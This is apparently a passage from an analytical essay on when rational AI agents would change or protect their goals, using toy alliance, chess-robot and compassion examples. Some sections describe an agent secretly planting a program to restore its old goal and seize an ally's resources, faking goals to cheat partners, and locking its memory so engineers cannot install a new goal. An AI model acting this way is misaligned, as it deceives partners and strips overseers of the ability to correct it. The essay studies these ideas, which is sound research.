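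The current-goal test can account for later changes, because the expected value of switching includes everything that follows from the switch. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent predicts both how its successor will act and which goals it will choose. In this story, however, the third machine arrives unexpectedly. If the paperclip maker had assigned probability p to such an offer, it would have valued the alliance at 150(1 − p) clips, which exceeds 100 only if p is below one third.

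That calculation assumes that the third machine would ignore a paperclip maker working alone. If the third machine would attack a lone paperclip maker too, and leave it with 60 clips, working alone is worth 100(1 − p) + 60p. The paperclip maker should then form the alliance if p is below about 0.45.

### Small steps in one direction

Small changes can also add up to a large change in an agent's goals even when everyone can foresee the result. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the essayist Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, but this one would hardly change his behavior, and he could give the money to charity. He takes it, and the person offers him another on the same terms.

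Suppose every version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing five percentage points of his pacifism, but no more. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills, when he will have 95% of his pacifism left. But the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he doesn't mind falling to 90%. He takes five more, and his successors do the same until one of them is killing people in the streets.

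Gandhi could refuse the first pill, but he would give up $5 million to avoid a change he considers harmless. Alexander suggests that he give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes more than five pills. He needs this threat because after five pills, when he is 95% Gandhi, he would like to move the limit to 90%.

Alexander finds the same pattern in someone who keeps playing a computer game after midnight, always for just ten more minutes. The player's preferences, like the present-biased agent's, change with time rather than with pills. Gandhi is better off than the player in one respect, because his preferences won't change unless he agrees to take a pill.

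### A clause that protects the original goal

Miller and colleagues suggest that the paperclip maker could add to its new utility function an enormous penalty for any later change of goals that would make things worse as measured by U1. If the penalty is more than 140, joining the third machine is worth less than the 60 units it would get from fighting, so it fights and keeps 60 clips instead of none.

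With the clause, the alliance is worth 150(1 − p) + 60p clips to the paperclip maker. This is more than 100 if p is below five ninths, so the paperclip maker can accept a much greater risk of meeting the third machine. But it can still end up with fewer than 100 clips, because the clause compares only the options available at the time. If a war would also leave no clips, the clause wouldn't stop the machine from surrendering.

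An agent that changes its goals several times could add a clause each time to protect the goal it is leaving. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, an earlier version of the paper, describes an agent that does this as it moves from U1 to U2 and then to U3. The agent would then make a further change only if that change was better by all its past goals. It would reject a change that gained 50 units by U1 but lost one by U2.

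The original agent cares only about U1, so it wouldn't want this. It might add a provision that limits its later selves' ability to write their own clauses. U1 would then be permanently protected, while later goals would be easy to replace.

This arrangement gives the thumbtack maker less reason to trust its partner. It formed the alliance because the paperclip maker had started to care about tacks, but that concern could disappear at the next change. The clause can also leave the thumbtack maker with far fewer tacks. If the third machine arrives, the thumbtack maker would get 400 tacks by joining, but its partner's refusal leads to a war that leaves 60.

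Whether the thumbtack maker should accept the clause anyway depends on p. If p is 0.2, the paperclip maker would form the alliance without the clause, so the thumbtack maker should insist on leaving it out. If p is 0.4, the paperclip maker would value an alliance without the clause at only 90 clips and would rather work alone. With the clause, each machine can expect 114 of its own product, more than the 100 it would make alone.

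The allies could avoid the quarrel by making their joint goal, U2, the smaller of the two totals instead of their average. The alliance would still be worth 150 and war 60, but joining the third machine would be worth 0, so both allies would refuse without any clause. This goal protects clips and tacks equally, but the allies would also turn down some good bargains, such as 140 clips and 1,000 tacks in place of 150 of each.

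### Going back in secret

The paperclip maker might also cheat by planting a hidden program, like the one in the Alice game, that would later restore U1. Suppose it would then seize the alliance's resources and make 200 clips and no tacks. Under U1, this is better than the 150 clips it gets as a loyal ally, so it has a reason to plant the program if its partner won't find it.

Under U2, 200 clips and no tacks are worth only 100, while the alliance is worth 150, so once the machine has adopted U2, it wants to stop the program from running. Omohundro's argument for protecting one's goals applies again, but now it favours the new goals. If the machine thinks there is a 10% chance that its earlier self planted such a program, it should be willing to give up to 5 units for a search that would certainly find and remove it.

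Miller and colleagues expect many kinds of AI to take precautions of this sort. In their story, the AI has come to care about people and briefly considers destroying itself so that it can never turn back into a pure paperclip maker. It decides against this because the chance of turning back is too low.

The machine has to account for these precautions before it makes the first change. If the search uses up resources that would have made 5 clips and 5 tacks, the alliance is worth 145 clips to it instead of 150.

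### Many agents competing to survive

So far, the machines have changed their goals because of particular encounters. Miller and colleagues also consider a world in which competition never lets up. They call an environment hyper-competitive if it meets four conditions:

1. Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
2. An AI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours will die.
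3. All the AIs have access to the same technology.
4. They don't cooperate to reduce the competition.

In their model, each AI meets a randomly chosen partner every day. The two play a game in which both could gain from cooperating, but each could also gain by cheating. They can agree to cooperate only by showing each other utility functions that favour cooperation with anyone who does the same. The result helps determine how many resources each gets that day.

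Let p now stand for the share of an AI's utility function that it devotes to influencing others, which leaves 1 − p for everything else it cares about. Miller and colleagues assume that a higher p always brings an AI more resources. They argue that if many of the AIs are struggling to survive, p will approach one.

Suppose a paperclip maker has p at 0.5 and its rivals move to 0.51. If it doesn't follow them, it will die and make no more clips. If it does, it will survive with 49% of its utility function still devoted to clips. It faces the same choice when its rivals move to 0.52, and again at 0.98. The safeguard clause doesn't help, because each step is better for clips than dying. The clause worked in the alliance story because the machine could refuse the alliance and keep 60 clips.

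One of the three gives his game theory students an example of the same process. A starving city asks Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, for help. He destroys its remaining food and promises to free 70% of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who injure themselves most. People compete by injuring themselves more and more, until survival is barely better than death. Miller and colleagues also compare the AIs to firms under perfect competition, where competition eliminates all their profits in the long run.

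#### Does the remaining weight protect the original goal?

Miller and colleagues expect a paperclip maker's concern for clips to shrink but never quite vanish, because the agent will probably have written a safeguard clause. They allow for exceptions, such as an agent that has fully achieved its goal or discovers that the goal made no sense. In their story, the surviving AI gives clips only a small weight but controls so many resources that it still devotes an enormous amount to them.

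That outcome isn't guaranteed. The allied paperclip maker gave clips half the weight in its utility function and still chose an outcome with no clips. An agent that gives clips a small weight will make them only if its other aims leave some resources that are best spent on clips.

The second condition raises another problem. If a higher p always helps, an AI that reserves 1% of its utility function for clips is slightly less competitive than one that reserves nothing, so it should die. A paperclip maker has no reason to give up that last 1%, since an agent with no interest in clips would do little to increase U1. But an AI that never cared about clips could replace it, so the population could reach a point that no paperclip maker would choose.

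#### Would p keep rising?

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that more weight always brings more resources. Alice would trust the agent's promise if the penalty for breaking it was above 4, so a penalty of 400 would have gained the agent nothing more. Miller and colleagues have in mind a different situation, in which people choose between possible allies. If Bill devotes 50% of his utility function to not betraying friends and Cindy devotes 51%, people would choose Cindy, other things being equal. Unlike a fixed standard of trustworthiness, this kind of comparison can drive p upwards without limit.

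The AIs might also agree on a maximum value of p. Each would worry that the others would cheat, but cheating would be fairly easy to notice because a new goal influences others only if they can see it. An AI could still show its new goal to one neighbour and hide it from everyone else. Miller and colleagues are unsure whether such an agreement would last.

Even if p did approach one, the survivors might not all have the same goals. Miller and colleagues stress that convergence on the same goals, which would count against the strong orthogonality thesis, is only a possibility. Different regions of space might favour different goals, and the best goal for one AI might depend on its rivals' goals.

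Suppose pairs of AIs compete for 10 units. An aggressive AI takes everything from a passive one, two passive AIs get 5 each, and two aggressive AIs fight until each has lost 5. If half the AIs are aggressive, both types average 2.5 units. Otherwise, the less common type does better. Competition in this example therefore maintains a mixture of the two types and doesn't produce a single best goal.

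### What economists found about competing preferences

In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the method that Dekel and colleagues later used, now called indirect evolution, in which preferences spread if they raise people's actual payoffs. They showed that a preference for reciprocity could survive in a simple game where players knew each other's preferences. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995), Güth found that people with a built-in incentive to return harm could be more successful, even though retaliating can't undo the damage. So a taste for revenge could evolve without an agent deliberately adopting it as a deterrent.

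*Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation* (Dufwenberg and Güth, 1997) applies the method to two firms that may care about sales as well as profit. In the earlier example of two such firms, the first firm's visible concern for sales raised its profit from 16 to 18 and cut the other's to 9.

The second firm can respond in the same way. If it adds 2.25 per unit sold to its own utility, its profit rises from 9 to about 10.1 and the first firm's falls to about 11.8. Neither firm gains from further changes once each adds 2.4 per unit. Each then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, less than the 16 it would have earned if neither had changed. Evolution leads to the same point, because a firm that put any other weight on sales would earn less against a firm that adds 2.4.

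Dufwenberg and Güth find that if the firms can't see each other's preferences, only a pure concern for profit is stable, so both firms earn 16.

In this example, the firms do worse when they can see each other's preferences, whereas Dekel and colleagues found that stable outcomes must then be efficient. The two results are compatible because the models allow different preferences. Dufwenberg and Güth's firms can differ only in how much they care about sales. Dekel and colleagues also allow preferences that lead people to cooperate with their own kind and treat everyone else as before. Two firms with such preferences could each make 3 units and earn 18, more than the 11.52 that Dufwenberg and Güth's firms earn.

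The hyper-competitive model has the same weak point. Competition may push p towards 1 if the AIs can only raise or lower it. If they can also read each other's goals and cooperate only with AIs that keep p low, they may be able to escape that pressure, although this would break the fourth condition.

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models people whose preferences and ability to deceive evolve together. Greater cognitive sophistication is costly, but it lets a person hide their preferences and intentions from less sophisticated opponents in some matches. In the other matches, the players see each other's preferences. Heller and Mohlin find that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under some further mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from cheating is less than the effective cost of deception.

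For example, suppose cheating a trusting partner gains 4 units and a more cunning player can manage it in half of all matches. The extra cunning gains 2 units per match on average, so it will spread if it uses up less than that. Among AIs, easier ways of faking a goal could therefore undermine cooperation even if most AIs could usually read each other's goals.

### Choosing goals and surviving with them

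Dufwenberg and Güth also compare evolution with deliberate choice. In their model of deliberate choice, each firm's owner hires a manager and designs the manager's contract. When everyone can see the contracts, the firms produce exactly as much as ordinary profit-seeking firms would, whereas evolution makes them more competitive. When the contracts and preferences are private, the two models give the same result.

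This doesn't show that an agent choosing its own goals would reach a different result from evolution. In the main version of the model, the managers earn a fixed amount for every unit they sell and ignore the rival's output, so a contract can't make the rival's manager cut back. An agent that rewrites its own utility function could keep its concern for profit and add a concern for sales, as the evolved firms do. If both firms in the example did this, each choosing the best response to the other, they would reach the same 2.4 per unit.

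The two processes agree here because both measure success by profit. They can disagree for a paperclip maker, which judges a new goal by how many clips it expects the goal to produce, while selection favours whatever helps an agent survive and spread. Suppose the machine could turn its own body into 1,000 clips, but would make only 800 if it survived. By U1, it should take itself apart. A population of such machines would disappear, and agents that cared more about surviving would remain.

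Selection can also change which goals are common even when every agent refuses to change its own. If a hundred AIs keep their original goals, with perfect goal-content integrity, and the ten that care most about survival outlast the rest, the typical goal will have changed. Competition among AIs could therefore make their goals more alike without giving any agent a reason to alter its own.

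## What does it cost to store the goal?

An agent with no rivals and no present bias can still have a reason to change its goals, because it may have a better use for the memory and computing time they take up.

### Comparing the cost with the risk

Let k be the cost of keeping some part of the utility function, p the chance that this part will ever make a difference, and L the loss if it is missing when that happens. The agent measures k and L by its present goals, U1. Apart from the effort of making the change, deleting the part passes the current-goal test if

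k > p × L

Bostrom's wording compares k only with p, but an agent may have good reason to guard against a one-in-a-million chance if enough is at stake.

Suppose the chess robot's utility function includes a long section on the value of different results in four-player chess. The robot could fill the same memory with openings that would win it 10 more ordinary games, so k is 10. The chance that anyone will invite it to a four-player tournament is 0.001, and playing in one would be worth as much to it as 5,000 ordinary wins. Without the section, it would see no value in the tournament and would decline. The expected loss from deletion is 0.001 × 5,000, or 5 wins, so deleting the section leaves the robot 5 wins ahead. Merely ignoring four-player chess wouldn't help, because the section would still fill the memory.

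Processing a stored goal can hurt performance as much as storing it does. Francis and Ram's *The Utility Problem in Case-Based Reasoning* discusses programs that solve new problems by recalling similar old ones. What such a program learns in order to improve can make it perform worse, because a larger memory takes longer to search. If consulting the four-player section reduced the robot's wins by an average of 0.001 per move, the robot would lose 10 wins over 10,000 moves, even if storing the section had no downside.

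Deletion doesn't always free the space the agent expects. *The ghosts of forgotten things* (2020) examines what happens in formal logic when someone removes a concept but keeps the connections that ran through it. If three acts count as cheating and cheating brings three penalties, that takes six rules. Without the concept of cheating, each act needs its own link to each penalty, which takes nine. Removing one concept never adds much, but removing many can make the set of rules exponentially larger. The robot avoids this problem only if nothing else in its utility function refers to the four-player section.

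### When the estimate is wrong

Omohundro's warning about changing circumstances applies even to small errors in the estimate. If four-player chess becomes fashionable and the chance of an invitation is really 0.003, deletion saves 10 wins but loses an expected 15. Deletion becomes a net loss once the chance exceeds 0.002, which is only twice the robot's estimate. An agent would need thousands of similar cases to tell a chance of 0.001 from one of 0.003, and it may not have any.

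Uncertainty about p doesn't by itself rule out deletion. If the robot is 70% sure that p is 0.001 and otherwise thinks it is 0.003, the average is 0.0016 and the expected loss from deletion is 8, still less than the 10 it would lose by storing the section. But deletion may be irreversible, so the robot may do better to wait until it knows more about p. Suppose it will learn the true value after a tenth of the storage period, and no invitation can arrive before then. Storing the section until then loses 1. If p proves to be 0.001, the robot deletes the section and expects to lose another 5. If p is 0.003, it keeps the section and loses another 9. The expected loss from waiting is 1 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9, or 7.2, which is less than the 8 from deleting at once.

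A robot that deletes the section by mistake won't try to restore it. When the invitation comes, the robot will decline without regret, because it no longer values four-player chess. Missing the 5,000 wins is a loss only under the original utility function, which the robot no longer has.

An agent can also underrate part of its goal because it seldom acts on that part. The agent whose taste for revenge frightened off its enemies had only a 5% chance of being attacked. If it decided it rarely needed that taste and visibly deleted it, the chance would return to 50%. Bostrom observes that in standard models, information has no value to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions, but that these models assume other agents can't see inside it. Likewise, to estimate what it would lose by deleting part of its goal, an agent has to predict how others would respond.

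### Archiving and compressing

Besides keeping the section in full or destroying it, the robot could replace the long list of values with a short formula that occasionally misjudges a result. It could also move the section to cheaper, slower storage and risk not retrieving it in time to prepare properly. Using invented figures, the options compare as follows, in ordinary wins.

| Option | Storage cost | Loss if the invitation comes | Expected total if p = 0.001 | Expected total if p = 0.003 |
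|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep in full | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Compress | 4 | 250 | 4.25 | 4.75 |
| Archive | 2 | 1,000 | 3 | 5 |
| Delete | 0 | 5,000 | 5 | 15 |

When p is 0.001, deletion beats keeping the section in full, but archiving beats both. Deletion is the best of the four options only if p is below 0.0005. A wrong estimate of p also matters much less with archiving or compressing. If p triples, the expected total rises by 2 for archiving and 0.5 for compressing, but by 10 for deletion.

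The robot must still want to open the archive. If its active utility function gives four-player chess no value, it will have no reason to fetch the archived section when the invitation arrives. It therefore has to keep a short clause that gives weight to whatever the archive contains. The robot has then moved part of its goal to the archive, but the goal is the same as before.

Compression preserves the goal exactly if the robot can reconstruct every value. An approximate formula changes the goal slightly. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025), a paper on designing memory for AI agents with fixed storage, has a comparable rule for summarising memories. The agent should merge them only if the distortion stays below a limit, which depends on how much loss of usefulness is acceptable.

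### Deleting a part that can no longer matter

None of this is an exception to goal preservation unless the goal's content changes. Content here means the values that the utility function gives to outcomes, however the agent writes them down.

Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants to accomplish X if a certain mathematical conjecture is false and Y if it is true. If the agent proves the conjecture, it can pursue Y without changing its utility function, but it might delete the part about X to save memory. A true conjecture couldn't have been false, so the shorter function gives the same value as the old one to every outcome that could occur. This case therefore isn't an exception, because the content of the goal hasn't changed.

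The agent should still allow for an error in its proof. If the chance of an error is one in a million, and deleting the part about X would then lose the agent 5,000 units, the expected loss from deletion is 0.005 units. Almost any saving in storage would justify deleting that part.

The chess robot's case is different because the invitation could still come. Its original utility function gives a four-player win a high value, and the shorter one gives it none. This is a genuine exception because the robot has changed the content of its final goal, expecting to do better by the original goal overall. If the invitation never comes, an observer would see that the robot had learned more openings but couldn't tell from its choices that it had stopped caring about four-player chess.

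### Translating a goal into a new picture of the world

An agent may also have to rewrite its goal when its beliefs about what exists change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, or may not include them at all. The agent can't plan until it works out what its goal means in the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states in a model of the world.

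A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since the agent's possible perceptions stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, partly because it gives the agent an incentive to tamper with its reward, as in wireheading.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. If U is a utility function on the states of the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to the old state it most resembles, the agent can value a new state s at U(φ(s)). If s resembles several old states, φ gives each a probability, and the agent averages their utilities.

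To find φ, he also uses a second map from the old model to the new one. With these maps, each model should be able to simulate the other. The agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's direct prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and it also compares the observations the two models predict. A search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

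De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new end squares with the old ones, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square almost equally between the old second and third. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

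The result is less obvious for other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. With the same map, the fourth of the five squares is worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. This amounts to reading "third square" as "next to the right end". Counting from the left would have led the agent to the middle square instead. Both descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor, so the old goal doesn't determine which one the agent should follow.

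De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes unmanageable for large ones. He leaves continuous models and changes to the agent's senses for others to address.

#### Does translation change the goal?

Bostrom treats translation as a change in how an agent represents its goal. That seems right when the old goal gives a clear answer and the translation agrees with it. An agent that wanted to reach the right end still wants to reach it. Goal-content integrity also gives the agent a reason to translate, because a goal can't guide its later choices if the agent can't apply that goal to its current understanding of the world.

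People seem to manage such translations fairly easily. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests this is because everything we value belongs to high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, so we can keep our values when physicists revise their account of what those things are made of. It leaves open what would happen if the high-level model changed radically. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* similarly proposes, as a default rule, that a new theory of what things are made of shouldn't affect what we value. It compares this to the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun, which explained the sunrise but didn't abolish it.

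The rule has its limits. In the online discussion *Which values are stable under ontology*, one participant points out that people didn't stop valuing each other when they learned that they were collections of atoms. Another replies that they would probably change their own values significantly if they came to believe that everything is physical, and that religious values may depend on God's having a unique status. If an agent's final goal is to please a god and it concludes that there isn't one, its new model may contain nothing that the goal refers to.

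Translation can preserve a goal, complete it or replace it. When the agent in the corridor chooses between two readings of "third square", it adds something its goal didn't contain. It can't use the current-goal test to choose, because the readings differ on what U1 requires. An agent that replaces a god with a new aim has changed its goal, but not because the change served the old one. Neither case is like the storage exception, in which U1 is clear and revising it serves U1 better than keeping it.

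### Little memory and plenty

Omohundro's "resource balance principle" is a better guide to the storage case than his general expectation that it will be rare. Under this principle, an agent should divide its resources so that a little more given to any use would add the same amount to expected utility. An agent that stores part of a goal therefore gives up whatever else it could have gained from the same memory, and that amount varies enormously between agents.

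The robot that wanted room for openings gave up 10 wins to store the four-player section. A robot that already holds nearly every useful opening might give up only 0.001 wins. With 5,000 wins at stake, it should keep the section unless the chance of an invitation is below one in five million. So the exception hardly matters for an agent with plenty of memory, unless consulting the part slows down its decisions. Even then, moving the part to an archive would usually solve the problem.

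The exception matters more to an agent with little memory, but such an agent may not have a goal large enough to trim. Bostrom qualifies the orthogonality thesis by saying that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motives, because they would take too much memory. The most likely candidates are agents whose goals were formed when they had more memory, such as one that has lost most of its hardware or has to fit a copy of itself into a small probe. The copy could leave part of the goal archived with the original. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. But the sea squirt discards an ability it no longer needs, which is much safer than discarding a goal.

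Current AI agents discard stored information to save space. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes forgetting as useful because it frees storage and removes outdated or conflicting material. *Forgetful but Faithful* recommends keeping the memories that add the most usefulness for the space they take, which works well when each further memory on a subject adds less than the one before. In both papers, the agent forgets memories and uses its task to decide which ones to keep.

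The distinction could fail in an agent that keeps its instructions and notes together in its context window, the limited amount of text that a language model can take into account at once. A routine that clears old text might then remove some of the instructions. This would change the agent's goal to save storage without anyone having compared k with p × L, so it would be the kind of accidental damage that Omohundro expects a rational agent to guard against.

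## Does the agent have preferences about its own preferences?

An agent that deletes part of its goal to save memory wants the deletion only for what it can do with the space. Other agents care directly about which goals they have, so they would want their goals changed even if the change saved nothing and nobody else knew about it.

### A goal of having no goal

Omohundro gives the example of an agent whose utility is the total future time for which the utility function stored inside it is zero. This can be read as the number of hours its memory holds a function that gives every outcome a value of 0. If the agent will run for 100 hours, it gets a utility of 100 by switching to such a function immediately, and 0 by keeping its present function throughout, whatever else it does.

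Changing its behaviour wouldn't help. The agent could sit idle for 100 hours, as an agent with no goals might, but it would get 0 utility if the old utility function were still in its memory. Modification independence fails here because two histories with the same outward actions have different utilities.

After the change, the agent is indifferent to everything, including whether its function stays at zero. Suppose its engineers would notice after 20 hours and give it the goal of playing chess. If the agent rewrites itself immediately, it gets only 20 hours at zero. If it first spends 5 hours locking its memory so that nobody can install another goal, it gets 95. It has to lock its memory before the rewrite, while it still cares about the result.

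### Becoming compassionate

Bostrom's example, the wish to become compassionate, is much more familiar. Someone who helps others in order to be admired may wish she were someone who would help them even without the admiration.

Suppose an agent values its output, which is now 100 units, and also values being compassionate as much as 15 units of output. If it became compassionate, it would spend some of its time on other people and produce only 90 units.

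| Option | Output | Value of being compassionate | Total by U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay as it is | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Help people without caring about them | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Become compassionate | 90 | 15 | 105 |

Changing gains the agent 5, measured by its present goals, so it should change if it loses less than 5 in the process. Pretending is the worst option, because the agent gives up output and gets nothing it values in return.

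The agent also has to predict how generous its successor will be. Suppose there is a chance p of a disaster in which the compassionate successor would give up 60 units of output instead of 10. The change is then worth 90(1 − p) + 40p + 15, or 105 − 50p, which is more than 100 only if p is below 0.1. The original agent can't count on its successor to stop at 10, and the successor won't want to change back, since changing back would mean helping fewer people.

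### Frankfurt, Jeffrey and Sen

A preference about which preferences to have is a second-order preference. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that attitudes of this kind distinguish persons from other creatures. He calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have a certain desire a second-order desire. He uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who treats addicts would have a second-order desire but no second-order volition if he wanted to feel their craving, to understand them better, without wanting to take the drug.

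Frankfurt compares three addicts. The unwilling addict acts on his desire for the drug but wishes it didn't move him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, wants the drug and has no view about whether to want it. If someone offered them a pill to end the craving, the unwilling addict would have a reason to take it and the willing addict a reason to refuse. The wanton would judge the pill only by whether it helped him get what he already wanted, and it wouldn't. In this respect Omohundro's chess robot is a wanton, because it protects its love of chess only to win games.

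Frankfurt's distinction affects the worked example. If U1 gives 15 units just for having some compassion, the agent could install a trace too weak ever to change a decision. It would keep its output of 100 and score 115. To rule this out, U1 has to require that compassion move the agent to act, as a second-order volition does. Bostrom's wording suggests this stronger requirement, since he describes an agent motivated by its values.

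In 1974 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a way to fit such attitudes into decision theory. In his theory, an agent ranks statements that might be true. "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is such a statement, so it can appear in the same ranking as "I smoke". A smoker might value the four possible combinations like this:

| | She prefers smoking | She prefers abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| She smokes | 7 | 2 |
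| She abstains | 4 | 10 |

Tonight she has the craving and can't get rid of it, so she smokes, because smoking is worth 7 to her and abstaining only 4. If she could take a pill that made her prefer abstaining, she would abstain and get 10. She should therefore take the pill if it costs her less than 3. Her preferences don't contradict each other, because one is between smoking and abstaining, and the other is between preferring to smoke and preferring to abstain. Her wish for different tastes doesn't make abstaining tonight any better, and it matters only when she can change or keep the tastes she has.

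In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen objected that economists expect a single ranking of outcomes to represent a person's interests, values and choices. He suggested that people can also rank the rankings themselves. Someone might place a fully moral ranking first, her actual ranking second, and a purely selfish one last.

Sen's idea is useful because an agent that can rewrite itself usually has more than one alternative to its present goals. Suppose the agent in the example values mild compassion at 8, and mild compassion would reduce its output by only 2. The total is then 106, so the agent should choose mild compassion over full compassion, even though it would prefer full compassion if output didn't matter.

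Some second-order preferences give an agent no reason to change its goals. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) sets out an economic model in which a person likes a preference if she likes behaving as if she had it. For example, she may value willingly giving up cake for fruit more than giving up fruit for cake. She can get what she values by picking the fruit, even if she still longs for the cake. Bostrom's agent can't satisfy its wish to be compassionate just by acting compassionately, because it cares about its motives as well as its conduct.

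### Do higher levels have special authority?

The philosopher Gary Watson argued in 1975 that a person's second-order preferences have no special authority over the first-order ones, even if they seem to express what the person really wants. In his view they are simply further desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. Another philosopher, A. C. W. Bethel, described someone who wants a Porsche and wishes he didn't. He might sensibly get rid of the wish, because it is spoiling his fun.

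Watson also asked why the series of desires should stop at the second level. If a first-order desire needs approval from a second-order one, the second-order desire seems to need approval from a third-order one, and so on. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one of his first-order desires. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Watson called this arbitrary, and Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

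The current-goal test gives higher-order preferences no special authority. The agent should become compassionate because fulfilling that wish gains it 15 units and loses it 10. If the wish were worth only 8, the agent should stay as it is. Third-order preferences, if the agent has any, go into the same sum. An endless series arises only if each preference needs approval from a higher one, and an agent can use its utility function to choose without such approval. Frankfurt wanted to know which of the unwilling addict's desires are truly his own. The sum doesn't answer that question, but we can predict whether an agent will change its goals without answering it.

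A more radical objection is that a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences it already has, in which case Jeffrey's description of the smoker can't be right. This is plausible for an agent that values preferences only for the actions they lead to. If it prefers chess to checkers, it should prefer to go on preferring chess, as Omohundro argued. The smoker is different because she minds having the craving itself. The objection applies to her only if a rational agent can't care about which cravings it has, and it is hard to see why it couldn't.

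### Is this an exception to goal protection?

The agent's wish to be compassionate was in U1 from the start, so we could say that the agent is only carrying out its goals. Becoming compassionate partly fulfils its goal, just as winning games fulfils the chess robot's. If someone offered to delete this wish before the agent could act on it, the agent would refuse, because deletion would lower its expected utility under U1 from 105 to 100. Omohundro's agent locks its memory for a similar reason. On this view, both agents are protecting what they want, which happens to concern their own goals.

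The best argument on the other side starts from Bostrom's prediction that an agent has reason to prevent changes to its final goals, whereas this agent has reason to make one. Afterwards it has a different utility function and will give up output in cases where the original agent wouldn't have. Omohundro's agent keeps nothing of its original goal. Someone who expected every rational agent to resist such a change would be wrong about both agents.

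It is more useful to count becoming compassionate as an exception to the prediction that an agent will keep its final goals, even though the agent judges the change by those goals. If serving U1 were enough to make a change an instance of goal protection, then adopting a taste for revenge or deleting a section on four-player chess would also be an instance, because every change that passes the current-goal test serves U1. Goal protection would then have no exceptions and would mean only that agents choose by their present goals.

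This case still differs from the others because the agent that becomes compassionate gets part of what it wants just by changing. The agent that adopts a taste for revenge, by contrast, does so to be attacked less, and would gladly do without it if its enemies went away.

### When the chooser can't value the result in advance

So far, the agent has known what being compassionate would be worth to it. People often choose to change without knowing what the change will be worth to them. Bostrom mentions that someone deciding to have a child may predict that she will come to value the child for its own sake, even though she doesn't particularly care about her future child now and may not like children in general.

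He suggests some explanations. She may want to become someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake. Or she may want certain experiences and a certain place in society, and the change in her values comes with them. People also have inconsistent goals and may want to change some of them to reduce the inconsistency.

Suppose she values her life without a child at 100 and life with a child at 80, not counting any wish to become a parent. If she also values becoming a parent at 30, life with a child totals 110 and the decision passes the current-goal test. If she has no such wish, the decision fails the test, however much she would love the child once it arrived.

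The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) thought that this kind of test misses what is difficult about "big decisions", meaning choices that are hard to undo and will change the chooser's deepest beliefs and desires. She tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. He later had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. She saw no neutral standard for choosing between his earlier standards, by which he was right to hesitate, and his later ones, by which he was right to go ahead. She also observed that people often avoid facing such decisions by drifting into them through small steps.

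L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a different problem. Some experiences are so unlike anything the chooser has had that she can't know what they will be like for her until she has them. In Paul's well-known example, the chooser has a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it, but that no human could understand why. The chooser therefore has no number to put on the left side of the current-goal test. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

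The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that we can treat uncertainty about how much we would value something like any other uncertainty. If the woman thinks that life with a child is equally likely to be worth 120 or 40 to her, she can use the average, 80. This seems right if she has some basis for the probabilities, such as what happened to people like her. Paul's concern is that she would then be relying on other people's experience for such a personal choice. That may be a good reason to find the method unsatisfying, but it still gives an answer.

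Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) also answers Ullmann-Margalit's problem, by counting the values of the chooser's other selves. The chooser gives each of her past, present and future selves a weight, then adds up the weighted values they place on an outcome. Suppose the woman has no wish to become a parent and values having the child at 80, but as a parent she would value her life at 150. If her present and future selves count equally, having the child is worth (80 + 150)/2, or 115. Remaining childless is worth 100 to both selves, so she should have the child. If the future self has weight w and the present self 1 − w, having the child is the better choice whenever w is more than 2/7.

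The current-goal test is equivalent to setting w to 0. Pettigrew's method also requires a common scale for the values of different selves, and he argues that such a scale is possible.

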